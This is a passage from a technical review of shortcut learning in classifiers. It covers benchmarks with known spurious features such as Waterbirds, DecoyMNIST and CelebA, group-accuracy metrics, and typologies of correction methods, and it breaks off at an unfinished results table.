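# Correcting shortcut behaviour in models: typologies of methods and benchmarks with known spurious features

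## Shortcuts, spurious features and how a correction is scored

Shortcut learning is a common failure of models trained on labelled examples to classify. Training data usually contain both core features, which determine the correct answer, and spurious features, which accompany it in those data without determining it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on the training data but fails when that feature no longer accompanies the answer. Researchers have proposed many correction methods, which are meant to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, but judging whether a method has worked is a separate problem.

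The usual image example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto scenes of land or water, and trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's appearance is the core feature, and the background is spurious because most waterbirds in the training set appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model that relies on the background can therefore do well on most of these images but fail when the bird and background don't match, as with a duck in a forest.

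Their text example comes from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The core feature is the meaning of the two sentences. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", which the paid workers who wrote the sentences often used in contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of all pairs but 76% of the pairs with a negation word, according to the counts in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024). A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "never" will be right about most of those pairs. It will be wrong about "The museum opens every day of the year" followed by "The museum never closes for a whole day", because the second sentence follows from the first.

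Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on both the task and the data. Ducks do spend more time near water than thrushes, and Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on that definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise, is not one a person would use, or does harm.

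The problem is variously called shortcut learning, spurious correlations, confounding, dataset bias, and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. Separate research communities formed around these names and mostly cite their own members, so similar methods have appeared more than once.

### Why training settles on the easier feature

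Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error over all training examples. This objective does not favour the core feature. If the bird and the background both reduce the error, the model tends to learn the simpler one first and may never learn the other. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough for a perfect score. Every network they trained relied only on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change the answers. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles made no difference.

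In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) have since worked out the mechanism for a small two-layer network. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR function), so neither input is informative alone. A third input matches the label by itself in nearly all examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so those examples produce almost no further error to learn from, and the XOR feature stays small. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the third input agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees with it. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the third input. The proof assumes that such disagreements become vanishingly rare.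 When their share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR but does not forget the shortcut.

More data can help, but not always. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A more complex feature takes longer to describe, and a network learns it only when it improves predictions enough to outweigh the longer description. On this account, a larger dataset can push a network off a trivial shortcut, but it can also lead the network to learn a complicated, unreliable cue, in which case a smaller dataset would have been safer. Predictive power is also an unreliable guide to which features a network will use, since *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that prefer one feature even though another predicts the label better.

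### Why a high test score hides the shortcut

Developers normally test a model on randomly held-out examples from the same dataset as its training data. This test set contains the same spurious correlation, so the shortcut works there too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three do well on a test set with the same layout, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

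The same difficulty affects model selection, which involves choosing settings and when to stop training based on performance on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same correlation, the model that uses the shortcut most consistently may well score highest.

### Groups, and two ways of averaging over them

A dataset in the style of Waterbirds might have 1,000 images, 500 of each class. A group is the set of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups, here with 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. The two groups of ten are minority groups because they are rare in training and their backgrounds point to the wrong class. A group label is an annotation that gives the value of the spurious feature for an example, here "water" or "land". Together with the class, it identifies the image's group.

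We can compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the bird and gets nine in ten images right, whatever the background.

| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| **Accuracy over all images** | | 98% | 90% |
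| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

Accuracy over all images weights each group by its size: 0.49 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.49 × 100% = 98%. By that measure the background classifier wins by eight points. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the groups, each group counting equally: (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 0%. The two group measures also catch different things. A coin toss would score 50% on average group accuracy, exactly like the background classifier, but its worst-group accuracy would be about 50% as well. Only the second figure reveals a model that is systematically wrong about some of the images. (When papers report plain "average accuracy", they usually mean the first kind of average, with each group weighted by its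 size in training.)

Trained networks can behave very much like the background classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used the same proportions to test correction methods on scarce data. In one of its tasks, Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small red square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Before correction, the network scored 97.5% on the 200 validation images, with an average group accuracy of 49.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, which means it misclassified one of the 196 majority images and all four minority images.

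The same network classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, because it had memorised the few exceptions. Group measures are therefore informative only on images the model has not seen. Sagawa and colleagues had found the same pattern on larger datasets. Their ordinarily trained models had at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in the training data. On new examples, average and worst-group accuracy were 97.3% and 60.0% for Waterbirds, and 82.5% and 65.7% for MultiNLI.

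A correction can raise average group accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender also trained a network to recognise smiling faces in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. They then applied Group DRO, which gives extra weight in training to the groups with the highest error. Average group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Each group had 4,850 test photographs, so the choice of test images cannot explain the drop, though another training run might have given a different result.

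Their other case, recognising blond hair with gender as the spurious feature, is weaker. Retraining the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. The smallest test group has only 165 photographs, so the decline amounts to about four photographs.

Delzer and Bender count both cases as improvements because they regard all groups as equally important. That is defensible for a benchmark but harder to accept if the worst-performing group consists of patients. Readers cannot decide for themselves if a comparison reports only one of the two figures.

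### Why the comparison needs a known core feature

Both measures work only if someone has already identified and labelled the spurious feature. If a team corrects a model on ordinary photographs and it stops reacting to the background, it may now be using the bird, but it may equally be using a photographer's watermark or some texture nobody has checked. If the test photographs share that correlation, the scores will look the same in either case.

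*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed that correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. Its dataset, UrbanCars, is used to classify cars as urban or country by body type. The images contain two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each matches the class in 95% of training images. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops when only one of the two doesn't match. With ordinary training, the drop was 14.6 points for the background and 11.3 for the object. They then applied Group DRO with labels for the background alone. The background drop shrank to 4.2 points, which would have looked like a success if they had checked only the background, but the object drop grew to 26.9.

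In the same paper, Li and colleagues discovered that many training photographs of cartons in ImageNet, the most widely used collection for image classification, carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and that models use it. Adding a similar watermark to the test photographs cut the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. An existing remedy for over-reliance on texture made this shortcut slightly worse, increasing the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36. Nobody could have scored the remedy on this shortcut before someone noticed the watermark.

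Li and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the corrected model relies more on whatever shortcut remains. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers another explanation. In a simplified linear model, each feature adds its strength to a total when it points to the right answer and subtracts it when it misleads. The answer is right if the total is positive. If the core feature has strength 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3, and only the watermark misleads, the total is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. Removing the background lowers the total to 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer becomes wrong even though the watermark is no stronger than before, because the background had happened to offset it. When both mislead, removing the background improves the total from −5 to −1.

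Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with a watermark added. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. A drop in one group's accuracy therefore does not prove that the model has started using a new shortcut, and a fair evaluation must include every combination of the spurious features.

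Ordinary data cannot show, even in principle, which feature will stay reliable. As Alavi notes, citing earlier work, two different causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature that is. Some information has to come from outside the data, and a task whose core and spurious features are both known supplies it. The experimenter can vary the background while holding the bird fixed, check each group separately, and see whether the model's answers depend on the bird. Where the spurious feature occupies a known part of the image, a wrong-reason score can add a second check by measuring how much of that region an explanation of the model's decision highlights.

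## Choosing or building a task with a known spurious feature

Building a task for comparing correction methods requires choosing the core feature, the spurious feature, how often the two occur together in training, how many exceptions remain, and how the test set differs from the training set. DecoyMNIST is the simplest of the standard tasks. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made it from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

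### Making the training set

Ross and colleagues kept the shape of the digit as the core feature and added a grey square, 4 pixels by 4, in a random corner of each 28-by-28 image. In the training set, the shade of the square is 255 − 25 × the digit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A 0 therefore comes with a white square, a 4 with a mid-grey square (155) and a 9 with a nearly black square (30). A network can classify every training image correctly using either the shape or the shade.

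A team can look for a spurious feature already in its data instead of adding one. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, some of these correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Using an existing feature makes the task more realistic, but the team can't choose the correlation's strength, and the data may contain other spurious correlations that nobody has noticed.

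The third decision is how strongly the two features correlate. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes a way to control this using 13 pairs of objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first object is present, and the second serves as the spurious feature. Each training set has 2,000 images, and each object in the pair appears in half of them. The share of images with the second object that also contain the first varies from 2.5% to 97.5% across training sets. At 50%, the second object carries no information about the first, while near either extreme it almost determines whether the first is present.

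Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the harm a shortcut causes depends on how easily the model can detect the spurious feature and learn the core one, as well as on the strength of the correlation. Adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds reduced the harm by their measure, and adding noise to the birds increased it. Two tasks with a 95% correlation can therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

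The number of exceptions is a separate choice from the strength of the correlation, because the correlation is a proportion and methods learn from a number of examples. A 95% correlation leaves 5 exceptions in 100 images but 5,000 in 100,000. DecoyMNIST has none, and nor does Waterbirds-100%, a version of Waterbirds described in *AIM* (2025) in which every training bird has the matching background. Without exceptions, a method that gives extra weight to minority examples cannot work, but one that relies on a person marking the spurious feature, such as the square in DecoyMNIST, still can.

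### Choosing the test set

The test set has to break the correlation, commonly by removing the spurious feature, randomising it, balancing it across the classes, or reversing it. Comparing three classifiers shows how much the choice matters. Two are the background-only and bird-only classifiers from the earlier example, and the third has been overcorrected, so it always predicts the opposite of what the background suggests.

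| Test set | Background only | Bird only | Opposite of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | about 50% | 90% | about 50% |
| Randomised | about 50% | 90% | about 50% |
| Balanced, average group accuracy | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Balanced, worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Reversed | 0% | 90% | 100% |

Removing the spurious feature shows whether a model can perform the task with the core feature alone, but not what it does when the spurious feature is present and misleading, which is usually the greater concern. Images with parts blanked out may also look unlike anything in training, so a model could score low because the images are unfamiliar.

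In a randomised test set, such as DecoyMNIST's, the feature is still present but carries no information about the label. If the test shades come from the same ten values as in training, about one square in ten will match its digit by chance, and a network that relies only on the shade will score about 10%. A single accuracy figure combines these chance matches with the misleading cases. An experimenter who records the shade of each square can separate them, but ten digits and ten shades make 100 groups, each with only about 100 of the 10,000 test images.

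Waterbirds has a balanced test set, with half of each class on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues chose this because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy reliably. They also balanced the validation set, and acknowledge that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one. Few developers have balanced validation data for a real problem, so Waterbirds scores are likely to be somewhat higher than a method would achieve in practice.

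Reversing the correlation in the test set is the harshest test for a model that still uses the shortcut. But a classifier that predicts the opposite of what the background indicates would score well, even though it would be useless on ordinary photographs. A reversed test set also contains no examples where the two features agree, so it cannot show whether a correction has lowered accuracy on those examples.

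### The standard image tasks

DecoyFMNIST adds the same grey squares as DecoyMNIST to Fashion-MNIST, which matches MNIST in size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares correction methods on three datasets: DecoyMNIST, DecoyFMNIST and ISIC19.

ISIC19 consists of about 21,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions, each labelled benign or malignant. Some of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin beside the lesion. The patches are a found feature, because no researcher added them for an experiment. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) uses a related collection from the same source and reports patches in about half of the benign images. It divides the data into benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions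 with one, and malignant lesions. It has no separate group for malignant lesions with a patch, where a model that treats patches as a sign that a lesion is benign would be most dangerous.

Friedrich and colleagues removed the patched images from their main test set and kept a second version in which every benign image has a patch. An ordinarily trained network scored 88.4% without patches and 93.0% with them. The malignant images are identical in the two sets, so the difference comes entirely from the benign ones. This suggests that the network uses the patches, but the comparison is not controlled, since the patched lesions may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

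Waterbirds offers more control. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using its pixel-by-pixel outlines, and placed them on oceans, lakes and forests from a collection of place photographs. They counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images, and 95% of each class has the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

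Researchers still regularly use Waterbirds, as in *SwordBench* (2026) and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). The outlines are part of the appeal because they already mark the background in every image. Without them, someone has to mark it by hand. For the background-swapping method, an annotator took a little over four hours to roughly mark the bird in 287 images. However, the pasted images look artificial, and *SpurLens* (2025) warns that a model that answers questions about images may answer wrongly for that reason rather than because of the background. This matters most for models that have never trained on such composites.

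CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a spurious feature that occurs naturally in the data. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues trained on 162,770 photographs, of which 1,387 show blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. The test set keeps the original imbalance because researchers can't generate more photographs of blond celebrities.

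The classes in the hair-colour task are also uneven, with far fewer blond people than dark-haired ones, as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out. A method could therefore raise worst-group accuracy just by giving more weight to the smaller class, without reducing the model's reliance on gender. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty of both CelebA and Waterbirds.

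Lynch and colleagues designed Spawrious to avoid this problem. Its 152,064 images show four dog breeds against six kinds of background, in equal numbers. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced the images from descriptions of the dog and its surroundings. A second model captioned each one, and Lynch and colleagues discarded images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the easiest setting, bulldogs appear in a desert in 97% of their images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. A correction method can use this difference as a hint that the correlation is unstable. The remaining images of every breed show a beach. In the test set, every bulldog stands on dirt, which was the labradors' background in training. The beach images lack the shortcut, but no training image contradicts it, so there are no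 minority groups in the strict sense.

In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds in the training set. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt and in jungle, and labradors and corgis only in snow and on beaches. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds but does not identify which one. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

Each version has three difficulty levels, which Lynch and colleagues set by how badly ordinary training did. A ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, scored 72%, 70% and 66% on the one-to-one levels and 73%, 51% and 47% on the many-to-many ones. Lynch and colleagues don't explain why some combinations are harder, so "hard" means hard for the networks they tried.

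Unlike the other tasks, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) labels features that a network already uses. Singla and Feizi took a network trained on ImageNet to resist small malicious changes to its input, because individual units in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the prediction. They showed crowd workers the five images that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted. Five workers judged whether that region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. Of the 1,160 units, 160 responded to spurious features. Singla and Feizi then used each unit's activation map to mark the same feature on 65 images.

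Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended this to all 1,000 classes and more than a million masks. They found at least one spurious feature for 357 classes. They also asked workers whether a unit's maps highlighted the same thing across many images. Workers said yes for 96% of core features but only 87% of spurious ones, so the masks for spurious regions are less reliable. Features are labelled core or spurious separately for each class, so mountains are spurious for the ibex and ski classes but core for the volcano class.

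An experimenter can test a model by adding noise to the core or the spurious region and measuring how far accuracy falls. A sound model should lose much more accuracy when the core region is noisy. But for the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features lowered it by less than 5%.

This approach needs features that occupy a specific region of the image. Singla and Feizi note that it may not work for features like gender, which aren't confined to one region. The same limit applies to any method in which a person marks the spurious region, so the hair-colour task suits methods that use group labels, and DecoyMNIST suits methods that use masks.

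### The two reference models

A corrected model's accuracy alone does not show how much the correction helped, so every comparison needs two reference models with the same design and training procedure. Experimenters train one normally on the biased data to see how much damage the shortcut does. They train the other on clean data, where the spurious feature is absent or unrelated to the class, to see how well the model can perform without the shortcut.

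In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the biased model scored 78.9% on DecoyMNIST and the clean one 98.8%. On DecoyFMNIST the scores were 58.3% and 89.1%. All four figures are averages over five training runs. (The two models did not face exactly the same test. The biased one saw images with random squares, and the clean one saw images with no squares.)

A simple way to combine these numbers is the share of the gap recovered:

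share recovered = (corrected − biased) / (clean − biased)

This is plain arithmetic, not a published measure. Suppose a correction raises accuracy by ten points on each task. On DecoyMNIST it recovers (88.9 − 78.9) / (98.8 − 78.9) = 10 / 19.9, or 50% of the gap. On DecoyFMNIST it recovers 10 / 30.8, or 32%, because the shortcut lowered accuracy more there.

The share is 0% if the correction does nothing and negative if it makes things worse. It can exceed 100% because the clean model is only a reference and a correction may help in other ways, for example by adding training images. The share is unreliable when the gap is small. The biased DecoyMNIST score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which hardly matters with a gap of 20 points but would make the share almost meaningless with a gap of 2 points.

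Reference scores from one paper cannot replace those from another, even when the task has the same name. Ross and colleagues used a small network without convolutional layers, and the squares reduced its performance far more than that of the convolutional network used by Friedrich and colleagues. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports another pair of scores, for a version with a square in all four corners.

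| DecoyMNIST as used by | Biased | Clean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55% | 96% | 41 |
| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | 72.5% | 98.7% | 26.2 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9% | 98.8% | 19.9 |

A corrected model that scores 79% would close more than half of the gap in the first row but almost none of the gap in the third.

### How a task goes wrong

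Some tasks have no clean reference. For example, nobody can photograph the ISIC19 lesions again without their patches, and leaving out the patched images would shrink the benign class and might remove lesions of a particular kind. When none of the corrections raised accuracy on the patch-free test images, Friedrich and colleagues could not tell from accuracy whether the methods had failed or there was no lost accuracy to recover.

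A study can also lack a clean reference by choice. Ghitu and colleagues built Decoy DERM by adding coloured corner patches to images of skin lesions. Ordinary training scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing between two classes. Their main comparison includes no model trained on clean images, so readers cannot tell how much of the error left after a correction comes from the patches and how much from the difficulty of the diagnosis.

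ISIC19 also contains other spurious features. After correcting a network for the patches, Friedrich and colleagues found that its attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. Removing patched images from the test set still leaves images with dark corners, so a network that switched from using patches to using dark corners could keep its score. Friedrich and colleagues therefore left ISIC19 out of their remaining experiments.

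A third problem arises when the model cannot use the spurious feature. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* cautions that a model may not rely on a correlation even when it is strong in the training set. Bell and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a network processes images only in greyscale but trains on digits whose colour indicates the class.

Bell and colleagues also built such a task, Animals vs. Plants, in which the spurious feature is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier on top of a trained network's features did no better than chance at telling the two continents apart. An ordinarily trained model's accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Uneven accuracy across groups therefore does not by itself prove that a model has taken a shortcut.

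Finally, ordinary training may not fail at all, leaving nothing to correct. Bell and colleagues found this with ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs used to study reliance on backgrounds. The standard deviation of accuracy between groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. The 22 training methods they compared, including ordinary training, also had similar worst-group accuracies, with a standard deviation of about 2 points against 5 for Waterbirds. A ranking of methods on ImageNetBG would therefore be very weak evidence of which ones remove a shortcut.

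## Sorting the correction methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of correction methods and several ways of sorting them. Some schemes sort methods by how a person's feedback enters the model, some by when in development the correction happens, and some by whether the correction changes the data or the model. A category helps someone choose a method if its members need the same information about the spurious feature, or at least perform similarly.

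### A loop with four modules

Friedrich and colleagues sort methods for explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which a model explains a prediction, a person corrects the explanation, and the model trains again with the correction. XIL extends active learning, in which a person only labels selected examples. A label can correct a wrong answer, but it can't correct a network that recognises a DecoyMNIST digit by its grey square, because the answer is already right.

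The XIL loop has four modules: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. Suppose a network trained on DecoyMNIST has learned to rely on the squares. One image still without feedback shows a 4 with a mid-grey square in the top right corner.

1. Select picks this image, either at random or by a rule such as preferring images about which the network is uncertain.
2. Explain produces the network's prediction, 4, and an attribution map, which highlights the square instead of the digit.
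3. Obtain collects the person's response. The person confirms the 4 but marks the square as irrelevant. The resulting feedback mask is a 28-by-28 grid with a 1 for each of the square's 16 pixels and a 0 for the other 768.
4. Revise adds the image and its mask to the annotated examples and trains the network on them. Training can penalise the network for using the marked pixels, or it can include copies of the image in which those pixels have random values.

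The loop repeats with other images until the budget for feedback runs out or the network is good enough.

Friedrich and colleagues describe six published methods as different settings of these modules. In their experiments, all six select images at random and obtain a mask, so they differ only in how they explain and revise. Most revise the model through the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

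| Method | Explain | Mask covers | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) | Input gradients: how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output | Spurious feature | Penalty in the loss |
| RRR-G | GradCAM: a coarse map computed from a convolutional layer | Spurious feature | Penalty in the loss |
| RBR (Right for Better Reasons) | Influence functions, which use second-order derivatives | Spurious feature | Penalty in the loss |
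| CDEP | Contextual decomposition: separates the marked region's contribution from that of the rest | Spurious feature | Penalty in the loss |
| HINT | GradCAM | Core feature | Reward in the loss |
| CE (CounterExamples) | LIME: estimates from altered copies of the input which parts matter | Spurious feature | Altered images added to the data |

RRR, RRR-G and RBR use the same basic penalty but different explainers. RRR-G and HINT use the same explainer, but RRR-G penalises and HINT rewards. A penalty discourages the network from using the square without specifying what to use instead, while a reward encourages it to use the digit but does not stop it from using the square as well.

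However, not all of the modules can be combined. GradCAM requires a convolutional network and input gradients require a differentiable model, while LIME works with any model. CE can use any explainer because the feedback reaches the model through new training images rather than through the explanation.

Friedrich and colleagues hypothesise that no XIL method is best on every criterion, because changing a module to improve performance on one tends to worsen it on another. CE fits this pattern because it works with any model and explainer but needed considerably more masks than the other methods. RRR fits it less well because it came within 0.3 points of the best accuracy on both DecoyMNIST and DecoyFMNIST, and a few dozen masks were enough to correct the network.

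The main comparison also provides little evidence about the interaction itself, because every training image had a mask from the start and nobody had to notice the square or decide whether it mattered.

### Detection and three places to intervene

Steinmann and colleagues cover a much wider range of methods in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They separate detection, which finds a shortcut, from mitigation, their word for correction.

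They distinguish four approaches to detection:

- Some methods look at which examples a model learns easily, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features. A deliberately small network, for instance, may pick up little besides the shortcut.
- Others alter the input in a way that should not matter. If slightly changing the balance of bass and treble in a recording changes a music classifier's answer, the classifier is probably relying on something irrelevant.
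- Explanation-based methods often group similar attribution maps and show them to a person. Samek (2024), in *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, gives the example of a group of aeroplane photographs in which the network was using an artefact at the edge of the image.
- Causal methods model how the data arose, or compare data from several environments, such as hospitals, to look for hidden influences.

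Mitigation can happen in the dataset, in the model, or at inference, when the trained model is in use. At the dataset level, a team might remove a watermark or paste birds onto random backgrounds. Model-level methods leave the correlation in the data and try to stop the model from learning it, for example with a penalty on its explanations or with Group DRO. At inference, a developer can change a language model's prompt. Some image models predict concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then use them to predict the class, so a person can correct a concept before the model predicts the class.

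The survey's table of mitigation methods has 68 entries, with 17 at the dataset level, 48 at the model level and 3 at inference. Knowing that a method works at the model level therefore narrows the choice very little. Steinmann and colleagues divide that level into eleven subgroups, including one called "miscellaneous".

Their scheme also separates methods that the XIL typology groups together. RRR and CE start from the same mask, but RRR belongs to the model level because it changes the loss, and CE belongs to the dataset level because it adds images.

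Detection and mitigation also overlap. Of the 26 works in the survey's detection table, seven also appear in its mitigation table. Several of these first select examples that are likely to contradict the shortcut and then give them more weight, so the detection step is of little use without the correction.

In practice, developers may need to alternate between finding shortcuts and correcting them. Samek describes a skin-lesion network whose developers corrected its reliance on pen marks, then on plasters, and then on rulers, looking for the next artefact after each correction.

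### Data, model and the steps of training

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a simpler split. Data-centric methods change the training data or how much each example counts. Model-centric methods change the training objective, the architecture or the way the model makes predictions. Correcting a concept by hand counts as model-centric because there is no separate group for inference.

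*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) covers only methods that use explanations to improve a model, whether or not they aim to remove a shortcut. It sorts these methods by the step of training that the explanation changes. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) lists four such steps: the data, the intermediate features, the loss, and the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight.

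Samek, a co-author of the scheme, illustrates the intermediate features with Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that identify a direction in the network's internal activations separating images with the artefact from images without it. A-ClArC shifts activations along this direction during further training, so that the network learns to ignore the artefact. P-ClArC suppresses the artefact's signal during prediction and needs no retraining.

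This scheme shows more clearly what a developer must be able to change. For example, a developer who can retrain a model but not alter its internals can still add images, but cannot use ClArC.

### Methods that fit two categories or none

Researchers classify several common methods differently. Steinmann and colleagues, for example, describe ClArC as dataset augmentation, and Müller and Berens also treat it as data-centric, but Samek groups it with methods that act on intermediate features. P-ClArC fits the first two descriptions poorly because it leaves the training data unchanged and acts only at prediction time.

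Steinmann and colleagues classify fine-tuning a trained model on reweighted examples as a model-level method, while Müller and Berens classify it as data-centric. Either choice is reasonable, because the method adjusts a trained model by changing how much each example counts.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well in every environment, such as every hospital. Steinmann and colleagues place it at the dataset level because someone first has to split the data into environments. Müller and Berens call it model-centric in their introduction and data-centric in their review of earlier work.

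For language models, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) add a prompt-centric group to the data-centric and model-centric ones in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. They count calibration as model-centric, although one form of it changes neither the model's weights nor its training data. This form gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", measures which answers the model favours anyway, and adjusts later answers to compensate.

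Other methods belong to two categories by design. IMPACTX, proposed by Apicella and colleagues, changes both the intermediate features and the loss. It first trains a classifier normally and computes an attribution map for each training image. It then trains a second branch of the network to reproduce those maps and passes the branch's internal features to a new classifier.

IMPACTX also shows that a method's category alone is a poor guide to whether it will remove a shortcut. Like RRR, it adds an explanation term to the loss, but it uses maps from the normally trained classifier instead of a person's mask. If that classifier relied on a watermark, the maps would probably highlight it, and the second branch would learn to do the same. Apicella and colleagues designed the method to raise accuracy on standard image collections, not to correct shortcuts.

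### Whether the category predicts the result

In the XIL comparison, ordinary training scored 58.3% on DecoyFMNIST, while the four penalty methods scored between 76.7% and 89.4%. CE, which changes the data, scored 87.7%, almost the same as RBR, a penalty method, at 87.6%.

HINT and RRR-G can be compared more directly because both use GradCAM. HINT, the reward method, was 20 points behind RRR-G, the penalty method, on DecoyFMNIST but less than one point behind on DecoyMNIST. The effect of choosing a reward over a penalty therefore depended heavily on the task, even with the same explainer.

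Müller and Berens provide a second test with methods that are more alike. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The spurious feature was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images. In one test set, they reversed this correlation. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing scores 50%.

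Three of the methods split the network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for sex, then penalise statistical dependence between the parts. They differ mainly in how they measure that dependence. Rebalancing, the data-centric alternative, repeats examples of rare combinations of diagnosis and sex until all combinations are about equally common.

| Method | AUROC, reversed test set | AUROC, balanced test set | Sex predicted from the diagnosis part |
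|---|---|---|---|
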